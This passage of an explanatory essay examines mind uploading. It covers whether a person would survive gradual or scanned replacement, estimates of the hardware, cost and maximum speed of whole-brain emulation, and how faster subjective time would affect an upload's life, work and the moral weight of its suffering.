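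Gradual replacement looks much safer. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, while he stays awake, keeps his job and notices no change. If Dave survives every step, he survives the whole series. Otherwise, replacing 1 percent of a brain can kill a person. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds, and asks why instant replacement should be any different.

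Hauskeller distrusts arguments from small steps. Water cooled one degree at a time stays liquid for many steps, but eventually it freezes. He argues that the self might also disappear at a critical point, even if nobody could see it happen. He shows that this is possible but gives no reason to expect such a point in the brain. His objection to the jump from gradual replacement to scanning is better. Scanning copies information, and he denies that a self is information. Two people completely absorbed in the same novel, reading at the same pace, might have exactly the same thoughts, but they would still be two readers.

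In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber offers a principled reason to accept gradual replacement and reject sudden replacement. Objects normally persist because their earlier states cause their later ones from within. When a mechanic changes one part of a car, most of the car carries on as before, but if the mechanic throws away every part and assembles the same model from new ones, the result is a new car. In gradual replacement, Dave's old neurons shape the state of each new chip, whereas in sudden replacement they have no time to do so.

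Weber is responding to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that no particular speed could mark the boundary between life and death. He explains why speed matters without setting a threshold. But causation of this kind comes in degrees, so survival might too, and a patient would want to know how much of him would survive.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan. However, destructive scanning is the only one of the two that engineers have some idea how to do.

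On Parfit's view, finding a boundary matters much less. If a surgeon could put the two halves of Dave's brain into two bodies, and both woke up with his memories, neither would be identical to Dave, but it would be strange to call the result as bad as death. An optimist can treat the harmless scan in the same way. This doesn't settle which of the two would own Dave's house, and accepting it means giving up a natural reason for wanting to survive. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that those who revise the idea of identity to make uploading possible must explain why anybody should want that kind of survival. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, considers whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it can't move us into a computer.

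### If a mind is a pattern

Many enthusiasts reply that a person is a pattern that persists as the body's atoms are replaced. Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, argues that the main problem is the assumption that we could still pick out and count individual minds after reducing them to patterns. If two machines run the same pattern, nothing in the pattern distinguishes one from the other. He considers whether a machine could be conscious a secondary issue, and whether the mind is a kind of computation irrelevant to the problem.

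Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, makes a similar point by comparing books with paintings. A novel survives if any accurate copy does, and no copy is more truly the novel than another, whereas a copy of a painting is not the painting itself. Minds can be uploaded if they are like novels but not if they are like paintings. If they are like novels, though, there could be thousands of copies with an equal claim to be you.

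One copy could be in pain while another is asleep, and a single person can't be both at once. This is a problem for anyone who replies that all the copies are one person, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* are one book. Olson objects that patterns don't do anything anyway. Only a thing that has the pattern can wake up or change its mind.

One way to repair the pattern view is to count the things that have the pattern, so that uploads on two servers are two individuals. But this makes identity depend on hardware again, which uploading was supposed to avoid. An upload might have to move to a new machine every few years, and each move would raise the same question about identity as the first scan. Cappuccio is also unsure whether embodied theories of mind, which tie a mind's identity to its physical details, can refute the pattern view.

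### What depends on the answers

If uploads are conscious, deleting one might be killing, and a failed experiment might be torture. We would also have to decide how much weight to give experiences that run faster than ours. These problems arise whether or not the upload is the original person. Even if Dave's upload is someone new, it could suffer, and Dave would have no more right to delete it than to kill his twin.

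A volunteer with a week to live gives up little by accepting a destructive scan, provided the upload won't be mistreated, but a healthy 30-year-old could lose fifty years of life. Jeffrey Brown, one of the MIT students in the McGovern Institute's piece, worries that people will sacrifice their health or their agency to build a digital model that isn't really them. People who arrange to have their brains preserved already face a version of this choice, since they can leave instructions about whether anyone may upload them.

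How an upload would treat other people mostly doesn't depend on whether it is conscious or whether it is the same person as the original. Chalmers's argument assumes that the conscious and unconscious versions of a brain would behave identically, and most of his critics accept this. An accurate upload would therefore act as generously or dishonestly as the original person, whether or not it felt anything and whether or not that person had survived the scan. However, on some theories caring requires a living body, so an upload might stop acting as though it cared. An upload's beliefs about its identity could also affect its behavior. If it thinks it is the original man, it may sue for his house, but if it thinks it is a copy, it may let his widow keep it.

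## How fast an emulation could run

A living brain can't run much faster than it does, because ion channels take time to open and transmitter takes time to cross a synapse. An emulation instead calculates the state of every neuron and synapse in short steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. A computer that finishes each step in 0.1 milliseconds runs the brain in real time, but one that takes a week per step gets the same results. An emulation can therefore run as fast as its hardware permits, provided that its virtual body and surroundings keep pace.

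Neuroscientists often quote a "real-time factor", which is the clock time needed to simulate one second of brain activity. This is the inverse of the speed factor, so a real-time factor of 65 means a speed factor of 1/65.

Running an upload faster is different from running more copies of it. One upload at ten times human speed and ten copies at human speed both do ten days of work in a day. The copies can split up a job that divides easily, such as reading ten thousand letters, but each has only a day to pursue any one line of thought. The fast upload can spend all ten days on a task where each step depends on the last, such as learning Finnish.

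Running an emulation faster would not make it more intelligent. A weak chess player with ten hours for each move will blunder less often than with one hour, but will still miss ideas that a grandmaster sees in seconds.

### A physical upper bound

The best-known high estimate comes from Robin Hanson, the economist who asked in 1994 what copying workers would do to wages. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson first compares how fast signals travel. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, or 1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> metres per second:

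1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> ÷ 120 ≈ 1.25 million

1.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> ÷ 0.5 = 300 million

If signal delays were the only limit, an emulated brain the size of a living one could run between one million and 300 million times faster, and a smaller one could run faster still. The low end matters more because all parts of an emulation have to run at the same speed, so the brain's fastest fibres set the limit.

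Hanson's second comparison is between calculation speeds. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest transistors switch in about 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), roughly 10 billion times faster. If a program needed only 10,000 of these switching times to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks quite complex parallel programs can run in that time, so this speedup seems feasible to him if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

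The figure of 10,000 cycles for 20 milliseconds of simulated time is a reasonable guess. Those 20 milliseconds contain 200 steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each step gets 50 cycles. A fairly detailed neuron model needs about 345 operations per step, so dedicated circuits would have to do about seven operations per cycle. A bigger problem is that no processor completes a cycle in one transistor's switching time, because signals pass through many transistors in each cycle. At the roughly 500 picoseconds per cycle of present chips, 10,000 cycles would give a speed factor of about 4,000.

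Neuron-like circuits can be much faster than neurons. *Scalable neuromorphic computing from autonomous spiking dynamics in a clockless reconfigurable chip* (2026) describes artificial neurons that exchange spikes without a central clock. A spike crosses the shortest connection in 11.2 nanoseconds, compared with around a millisecond between neighbouring neurons in a brain, and the chip's designers could have made that delay shorter. But each connection has one of only two strengths, which are built into the circuit. An emulation needs trillions of different strengths, and they have to change as the upload learns.

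### What real time would take

Nobody knows how much computing a brain emulation needs, because nobody knows how much detail it must include. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap ran from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second. For a concrete figure, they analyse two reference models. In the more detailed one, every neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels, and every synapse has a stock of transmitter that runs down with use. In real time, this model requires:

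neurons: 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 3.45 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

synapses: 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8 × 10<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

The synapses account for 98 percent of the total. Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the relevant kind. Its advertised speed for AI is much higher, but that relies on circuits for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, which help little with the brain's sparse wiring. About 209,000 H100s could do the arithmetic, but fetching the data, at 16 bytes per synapse 10,000 times a second, would take about 9 million H100s.

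Most of this work is unnecessary. A typical synapse receives only a few spikes a second, and between spikes its variables decay along a known curve. An event-driven program updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating all the change since the last spike at once. For a synapse that receives one spike a second, this takes about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. The saving for the whole brain is smaller, perhaps 10-fold to 50-fold, because the neurons still need constant updating and the program must track every spike. Storing numbers less precisely doubles the speed of each chip. Adding long-term learning, which the reference model omits, roughly doubles the work.

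After these changes, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but they wouldn't have enough memory to store the state of the brain. With learning included, the state of the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need more than 40,000 of them. Deleting the weakest synapses could reduce this to 20,000 or even 10,000, but nobody has tested such deletions in a detailed brain model, and an upload might lose memories.

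One recent method saves far more memory but wouldn't work for an upload. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. In tests on part of the model, they reduced memory use to about a fifth by regenerating each neuron's connections from a random number generator whenever the neuron fired, instead of storing them. This is possible because the model's connections were random to begin with and never changed, but a particular person's connections aren't random, and they do change.

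Renting 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, but prices have since risen. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reported that H100 rents climbed from just under $2 at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents in late October were 35 percent above January's level, or about $2.70. One cloud company has charged on-demand customers $4.50 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At these rates, the same 20,000 chips would cost $54,000 to $90,000 an hour in late 2026.

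### Fitting the work into each step

To run *N* times faster than real time, the computer has to complete each 0.1-millisecond step in 100/*N* microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip has 4.3 million neurons to update:

4.3 × 10<sup>6</sup> neurons × 345 operations ÷ (1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second) ≈ 11 microseconds

The computer also has to deliver spikes and pass them between chips, and every chip has to wait for the slowest.

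| Speed factor | Time per step | Time left after updating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10 | 10 microseconds | none |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | none |

A factor of 5 is therefore plausible on this hardware, but 10 is not. Even 5 may be optimistic, because the table leaves out memory traffic. Suppose each arriving spike moves 64 bytes in and out of memory. An H100's top memory speed is about 3 terabytes per second, but chips handle such scattered requests at perhaps 10 to 30 percent of their top speed. If every synapse receives one spike a second, 20,000 chips could run the emulation at only 0.6 to 1.7 times real time. Deleting half the synapses would double that. To reach 5, programmers would have to arrange the data so that chips could read it in long runs.

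The largest simulations have been much slower. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) ran a model of 86 billion neurons at about 1/120 of real time when the neurons fired 30 times a second, and at 1/65 when they fired 7 times a second. An upload's speed could likewise vary with how active its brain was, unless the owner kept enough spare hardware for the busiest moments.

### More chips and the delays between them

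The table assumes a fixed number of chips. With 200,000 chips, each would have a tenth as many neurons, and updating them would take about 1.1 microseconds. That would allow a speedup factor of about 90, but only if the chips could also exchange spikes in time. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop across the network, which is longer than a whole step at a factor of 100.

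The brain's own delays make this limit less strict. A spike may need many milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so the computer can send the message long before it is due at the receiving neuron. In Feng's simulation, the average message had about 76 steps to arrive. If every connection between chips had a delay of at least a millisecond, the chips would need to exchange spikes only once per millisecond of brain time. At a speed-up of 100, that would give them 10 microseconds per exchange instead of one. But neighbouring neurons have much shorter delays, and however a modeller divides up the cortex, some neighbours will end up on different chips. Network delay therefore makes high speeds difficult but doesn't rule out every speed-up above 100.

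In experiments, adding machines sped up a brain simulation, but with diminishing returns. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of machines running the whole-brain model, it ran about 3.8 times as fast. When the full set of machines simulated only half a brain, efficiency fell to 71 percent, because the program could no longer complete its communication while other work was running.

A much smaller network has already reached the limit. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 77,000 neurons, about as many as lie beneath a square millimetre of cortex. They used Graphcore chips, which place a little fast memory beside each of their 1,472 processor cores. The model ran at 22.7 times real time on four chips, a record for this standard test, but at no more than 15.6 times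 real time on eight. Delivering spikes took the most time and updating the neurons took the least.

Neuroscientists would like to run brain models at 100 times real time so that they could study learning that takes days. They haven't reached that speed even with a network a million times smaller than a human brain, made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with fixed synapses.

### Coarser steps, simpler neurons and other chips

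Steps of 1 millisecond would give the computer ten times as long to calculate each one as steps of 0.1 milliseconds. But a spike lasts only about a millisecond, so detailed equations would miss its shape or break down. Step length can also affect simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues note that changing it alters the behaviour of one popular two-variable neuron model.

The choice of neuron model makes a bigger difference. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with about 3,450 for the five-compartment model. Updating 4.3 million integrate-and-fire neurons would take less than 0.2 microseconds per step, so communication would become the main limit on speed. If faithful emulation requires 500 compartments per neuron, updating the neurons would take about 1.1 milliseconds per step, and the 20,000 chips would run the emulation at less than a tenth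 of real-time speed.

Engineers have also built neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and compute mainly when spikes arrive. One large system, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons but only 128 billion synapses, or about 110 per neuron. Matching the human brain's synapses would take about 1,300 of these machines. Intel's chips also restrict the types of neuron, the delays and the precision of the synapses, so they might not be able to run the model an emulation needs.

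A German system called BrainScaleS-2 uses analogue circuits that run about 1,000 times faster than living neurons. Each chip has 131,072 synapses, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that their 77,000-neuron network would need more than 2,000 chips. A human brain would need about 1.3 billion. The system shows that electronic neurons can run this fast, but not that enough chips can be connected for networks of these sizes.

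Another option is to train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would probably be enough to perform the brain's tasks, about 1/14,000 of what the detailed model needs before any savings. If so, an upload compressed this way might run on a handful of chips, perhaps very fast. Imitating the next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy, but imitating how a person's beliefs and memories change over years could require running the full emulation for years of subjective time to produce the training data.

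A network trained only on behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because it would lack the internal processes that caused the original's behaviour. Training separate networks to reproduce the spikes of separate brain regions would preserve more of those processes. Either way, anyone who quotes a high speed for a compressed upload also has to show that it is a copy of the same person.

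### From five to a million

The estimates differ widely because Hanson considers what the fastest electronics would permit, while the 20,000-chip calculation is based on chips people can rent today. Most of the difference comes from two features of present chips. An H100 has about 17,000 arithmetic units, so each unit has to update about 250 neurons in turn. Each unit also runs at the processor's clock speed, which is about 330 times slower than the fastest transistors switch.

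If updating the neurons were the only limit, an emulation could run about 9 times as fast as a biological brain. Giving every neuron its own arithmetic unit would raise that to about 2,300 times. Running those units at the transistors' switching speed would raise it to more than 700,000 times, close to Hanson's figure of a million.

The machine would also have to be small. Hanson's calculation assumes a computer the size of a brain, but 20,000 GPUs fill a large hall. A signal at half the speed of light takes about 0.7 microseconds to cross a 100-metre hall, while the fastest nerve fibres take 1.25 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Signal delays alone would therefore limit an emulation in such a hall to about 1,900 times the speed of a biological brain.

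Packing the hardware into a smaller space makes it harder to cool. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. At that rate, an emulation with 170 trillion synapses, each receiving one spike a second, would use 2.2 megawatts in real time. At a million times real time, it would use 2.2 terawatts, more than half of the world's average electricity output. The brain uses about 20 watts, so a computer as efficient as the brain would need 20 megawatts at that speed, which a single data centre can supply.

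A million-fold speedup would break no known law of physics, but it would require hardware about 100,000 times more efficient than today's and far more compact. Hanson mentions energy and cooling as a proviso, but these, along with memory and communication, will probably determine how fast emulations can run for the foreseeable future.

### What extra speed costs

Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation should be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range. The brain is so parallel that a computer can divide the work among more and more processors. Doubling the speed then takes twice the hardware for half as long, so an hour of subjective time costs the same. He calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap speed". Above that speed, each increase costs more than the last.

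On present chips, an upload could run somewhat faster at no extra rental cost, because memory determines how many chips the owner has to rent. An upload at twice real time needs the same 20,000 chips as one in real time. At $2.70 per chip per hour, a subjective hour would cost $54,000 at real-time speed and about $11,000 at five times that speed, if the chips could reach it. Even $11,000 is more than 50 times the $200 a senior professional might charge for an hour. Going faster than those chips allow would require more of them. The cost per subjective hour would then stay roughly level as long as the extra chips worked efficiently, as they did in Feng's whole-brain test. In Schöfmann's small network, extra chips had already stopped helping at eight chips, where twice the hardware gave less speed.

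Owners might also run an upload slowly to save money. Halving the speed halves the computing an emulation needs, but not the memory, so slowing down is worthwhile only until memory becomes the main cost (Grace 2015, *Time flies when robots rule the earth*). Hanson used the prices and brain estimates available in 2015 to calculate that the slowest emulations would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

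Slowing an upload down on GPUs saves no money while its brain state stays in the chips' own memory, because the owner still has to rent the chips. It would be cheaper to run the upload at full speed for a while, copy its state to ordinary storage and give up the chips until its next turn. Cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month, so keeping two petabytes would cost around $55 an hour. At late-2026 chip rents, storage would cost as much as computing once the upload's average speed fell to between 1/200 and 1/1,000 of real time. Longer pauses would still save money, but each further slowdown would save less. Hanson's slowest speeds are far lower because his estimate implies that computing is much more expensive relative to storage.

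## What life at a different speed would be like

To an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain, time would seem to pass normally if its virtual world were sped up by the same factor. A virtual kettle would still seem to take three minutes to boil. The upload would notice its speed only when it dealt with something outside that world, such as a person on the telephone.

The table compares clock time with subjective time for speedups of 5, 1,000 and a million. Chips now on the market might reach a factor of 5. Robin Hanson considers 1,000 typical of a society of uploads. A factor of a million would need far better hardware than anyone has.

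| Speed factor | A one-second pause feels like | A subjective day takes | A 30-day month feels like | Two minds can talk without delay within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 seconds | 4.8 hours | 5 months | 3,000 km |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 86 seconds | 82 years | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 0.09 seconds | 82,000 years | 15 m |

The distances follow from human reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second. People barely notice a delay shorter than that. For a mind running *N* times faster, the limit is *N* times shorter, and a signal has to travel there and back at no more than the speed of light:

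300,000 km/s × 0.1 s ÷ 2*N* = 15,000 km ÷ *N*

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) also gives 15 kilometres for minds at 1,000 times human speed. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre, so over ordinary cables the three distances would be roughly 2,000 kilometres, 10 kilometres and 10 metres.

### Dealing with slower people

An upload running at five times human speed would hear someone who speaks at 150 words a minute say one word every two seconds, in a voice more than two octaves too low unless software raised the pitch. This would be tedious but bearable. An email reply that came the next day would seem to take five days, about as long as a letter. The upload could keep its old friends and work with ordinary colleagues, mostly in writing.

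To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, almost seven minutes would pass between one spoken word and the next. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) imagine an upload at this speed who sees somebody drop a coffee mug, then finishes the newspaper and sends a few emails before it lands. A mug takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be seven and a half minutes for the upload. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes a similar scene from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a mind at 10,000 times human speed watches a teacup fall for several hours. A fall from one metre would take an hour and a quarter at that speed.

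To an upload running a million times faster than a human brain, the question "How are you today?" would seem to last more than 18 days. The upload would live through a year every 31 seconds. Even other fast minds would be hard to reach unless they were in the same room. *Upload/Download*, a post on a futurist mailing list, says light takes 2/15 of a second to circle the Earth, which would feel like a day and a half to such a mind. The post asks how much delay of this kind a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller ones.

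Uploads could avoid some of these problems by changing speed. A woman who normally ran at 1,000 times human speed could slow down to human speed for an hour's call with her mother. But if her colleagues stayed at 1,000, they would do almost six weeks of work during the call. Hanson therefore expects uploads to gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, so that everyone has many others to interact with at the same speed.

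Uploads could also run slower than people. At a thousandth of human speed, a calendar year would feel like less than nine hours. Hanson suggests this as a cheap form of retirement. The retiree would see more of the future, but would depend on other people to keep the computer running through wars and bankruptcies that seemed to come every few minutes. Grace calculates that at the slowest speeds Hanson thinks would save money, a mind running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

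### Small bodies and virtual ones

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed could not comfortably control a human-sized robot. Raising an arm takes about half a second, which would feel like more than eight minutes to the upload. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that our reaction time roughly matches the time our limbs take to move. To keep that match, a mind that runs 16 times faster needs a body 16 times shorter.

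The reason is that small bodies move quickly. If an engineer shrinks a body to a length *L* without changing its shape, its muscles lose strength in proportion to *L*<sup>2</sup>, because strength depends on a muscle's cross-section. Its weight falls faster, in proportion to *L*<sup>3</sup>, so its limbs can accelerate more, in proportion to 1/*L*. They also have less far to go:

time to move a limb ∝ √(distance ÷ acceleration) = √(*L* ÷ (1/*L*)) = *L*

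A body a thousandth of the usual height can move a thousand times as fast. In Hanson's scenario, uploads running at 1,000 times human speed have bodies about a millimetre tall.

In such a body, a fall from waist height would take about 14 milliseconds, or 14 subjective seconds, so gravity would seem very weak. Wind would be a serious danger, because a small body has a large surface area for its weight.

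The computer would also have to fit inside the body or control it from nearby. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes people 7 millimetres tall who run at 260 times human speed. Their brains are mechanical computers with molecule-sized parts, a kind nobody has built, and each uses about 16 watts. These people would glow in air, so some might live underwater to keep cool. Billions could fit in one high-rise building, under an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day. If the computer instead filled a large hall, a tiny body would need a radio link to it, and the 15-kilometre limit would apply to the distance between body and brain.

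Most fast uploads would probably do without physical bodies. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, mentions two ways to cope with a slow world, being tiny or being virtual, and virtual bodies are much easier to make. But the software that draws the virtual world would have to run faster too. An ordinary display shows about 60 images a second, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would need 60,000.

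Other software would seem slow too. A calculation that takes an ordinary computer a minute would seem to take about 17 hours to an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human brain. Hanson expects fast uploads to use computers less than we do and to work more things out in their heads. He describes their surroundings as "a world of granite and rock", where almost nothing changes while they watch.

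### Work that fast thinking can't hurry

Suppose a team needs 100 days to develop a new battery. It spends 10 days thinking, 60 building and testing cells, and 30 waiting for parts and safety approval. If uploads do the thinking *N* times faster, the project takes

90 + 10/*N* days

At a factor of 5 that is 92 days, and at 1,000 it is 90 days and about 14 minutes. Infinitely fast thinking would still save only a tenth of the time. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

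1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to predict how much faster a program will run when only part of it is sped up. The result depends mostly on *p*. A speed factor of 1,000 would make a whole project 91 times faster for a mathematician who spends 99 percent of it thinking, but only 1.1 times faster for the battery team.

The formula assumes that the other 90 days are fixed, but uploads could use their extra time to plan. If a few subjective years of thought showed the battery team how to do without half its tests, the project would take 60 days. That would save three times as much time as faster thinking alone. But thinking can't supply measurements that nobody has made, and it can't make concrete harden faster. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its standard strength, which is 77 subjective years for an upload running 1,000 times faster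 than a human.

Speeding up an upload would not speed up other people's decisions. If a safety regulator took 30 days to answer, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 82 subjective years, so it would presumably pause itself or work on something else. If the regulator and the suppliers were uploads too, they could decide faster, but trucks would still take as long to deliver the parts.

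Hanson accepted many of these limits in 1994. He wrote that the first uploads would have mostly human colleagues and would manage machinery designed for human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the cost. They could read textbooks quickly, but people learn most jobs largely by working alongside others. Later, when many uploads worked together, whole communities could standardise on a higher speed. Speed would still depend on the job, so programmers and managers would run fast and an upload driving a slow truck would run slowly.

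Hanson also thinks speed alone would do little for economic growth. He forecasts that the economy would double about every month, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. In Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan calls this forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He points to hundreds of possible bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources, and adds that ordinary people would have to do any essential task that uploads did badly. Caplan would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

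The dispute affects how fast uploads would want to run, because Hanson's figure of 1,000 is a compromise. Faster minds have to live closer together, while slower ones would find that their jobs had changed before their careers were over. If a career lasts about a subjective century and jobs change each time the economy doubles, the speed at which a career just fits is

100 years ÷ 1 month = 1,200

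The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. At that rate the same calculation gives a factor of about 7, so if Caplan is right about growth, uploads would have much less reason to run at 1,000 times human speed.

### Growing old by experience

An emulated brain might still wear out, even though it would not age biologically. Hanson argues that complex systems become harder to change as they adapt to particular circumstances. Programmers find that old software becomes fragile after years of modification, and older people tend to know more than the young but learn new skills less easily. In 1994 he guessed that uploads might lose the ability to learn, or go mad in some unknown way, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. He later expected them to become uncompetitive sooner, and told The Jim Rutt Show that they would need to retire after roughly a century.

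An upload running at 5 times human speed would experience a century in 20 years. At 1,000 times, a century would take 36 days, and at a million times, 53 minutes. If a mind stays flexible for three centuries, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would lose that flexibility in less than four months. Its human friends would see someone quick and curious become rigid and out of date in that time.

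The evidence for this kind of ageing is weak. In living people, experience and physical ageing go together, so nobody knows how much each contributes to the decline in learning. If most of the decline comes from deteriorating cells and blood vessels, an emulation that left out the deterioration might go on learning for much longer. If it comes from the way experience changes synapses, a faithful emulation would have the same problem, because it would copy that process. Nobody has lived for even 130 years, so we can only guess what 300 years of memories would do to a human mind.

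Owners could save a copy of an upload at its best age and start again from that copy. Hanson expects them to train one upload, save it, and make many copies for work. But this would not rejuvenate the old upload, which would still exist, tired but more experienced than the restored copy. The restored copy would remember nothing after the backup.

High speed would also make neglect dangerous. If an engineer started an upload at 1,000 times human speed on Friday evening and came back 60 hours later, the upload would have experienced almost seven years alone. Hanson thinks an upload without some connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Anyone running a fast upload would have to schedule its company and care according to the time it experiences.

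### Does a fast minute count for more?

If that upload can suffer, it matters whether the engineer caused two and a half days of loneliness or seven years of it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that when the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, subjective duration is what counts. They state the principle without arguing for it.

Subjective duration in this sense is different from how long an experience seems. A stimulant can make an hour seem longer by making a person's thoughts jump about, but it probably doesn't much change how fast the brain computes. Speeding up an upload, by contrast, changes the rate of everything in its mind.

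If an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human brain were sentenced to four years in prison, a court would have to decide whether to count calendar or subjective years. Four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in about a day and a half. Lawmakers have never had to choose between the two, because human brains all run at about the same speed.

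Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) argues for counting subjective time, on the grounds that if two experiences feel exactly alike to the people having them, neither can be worse in itself. A subjective hour of toothache in an emulated brain feels the same at any speed, so it is equally bad. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, and others in the same online discussion reached this conclusion by thinking about computation. If a program produces an experience in 20 steps, running those steps faster shortens the time the experience takes but doesn't change how much of it there is.

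In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects the idea that an experience matters more because it feels longer. He first separates felt duration from a belief about how long the experience lasted. A woman who is in pain for six minutes but is sure it lasted five is no better off for her mistake. So if felt duration matters, it has to be something in the experience itself, and Mogensen considers two theories of what that could be.

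On one theory, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only seconds. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are faster. Fear or attention might make the pain more intense, but that is different from making it longer.

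The second theory treats experience as a series of frames, like a film. A mind with more frames per second would feel more time pass. Some animals seem to see in shorter frames than people do. People stop noticing a lamp's flicker at about 60 flashes a second, while some insects still see it at 200 or more. Mogensen replies that a mind with continuous experience, with no frames to count, seems possible. If its whole experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second, which is absurd.

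Frames could still matter if there were unconscious gaps between them. Suppose each moment of pain lasts 10 milliseconds and is followed by a 40-millisecond gap. Removing the gaps and packing the moments together would make a minute five times as painful. In general, this can make a minute at most 1 + *y*/*x* times as painful, where *x* is the length of a moment and *y* the length of a gap. For a minute to become 1,000 times worse, ordinary pain would have to be absent 99.9 percent of the time. The minute would be worse because pain filled more of the clock time, not because it felt longer.

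### The same brain at two speeds

Many people find thought experiments about copies more persuasive than theories of time. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her whole life twice, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Every experience is the same in both runs, so it seems neither life can contain more pleasure or pain than the other.

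Mogensen answers that whether the two lives are "the same" depends on how we match their moments. If we match them by the clock, the lives differ almost everywhere, because one Simone is at school while the other is already old. If we match them by subjective time, they are identical, but this assumes that subjective time is the right measure. It is also not enough that some way of matching them exists. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second in one case and for two in another. We can pair every moment of the first pain with an indistinguishable moment of the second, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

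Mogensen finds the argument from computation no more convincing. Standard mathematical models of computation list a machine's steps but not how long each step takes. Experience happens in time, so we can't conclude that duration is unimportant just because these models leave it out.

Defenders of subjective time can reply without mentioning computation. Two identical brains could go through the same physical events, except that in one every signal travels twice as fast and every interval between spikes is half as long. It is hard to believe that the slower brain suffers twice as much from the same toothache. Mogensen could answer that this again treats time as irrelevant without showing that it is. But the example avoids the problem with the constant pain, because the same amount happens in the fast and slow brains, whereas more happens in a brain that hurts for two seconds instead of one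 at the same speed.

This suggests that longer pains are normally worse because they contain more painful events, and that neither clock time nor felt time matters in itself. The working paper *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2023) leaves room for such a view, since it offers no positive case for clock time and gives some credence to the idea that neither measure is fundamental. It would be difficult to compare the number of events in a person and a hummingbird, because their brains do different things, but it is easy to compare two runs of one emulation, because every event in one run has a counterpart in the other.

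The views differ widely on how bad one clock minute of pain is for an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. In that minute, the upload goes through almost 17 subjective hours of pain. Under Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, this is as bad as 17 hours of equally intense pain in an ordinary person, and counting events gives the same answer. If only clock time counts, it is as bad as one minute of such pain in an ordinary person. Mogensen argues that feeling longer doesn't make the pain worse, but his argument doesn't settle whether something else does.

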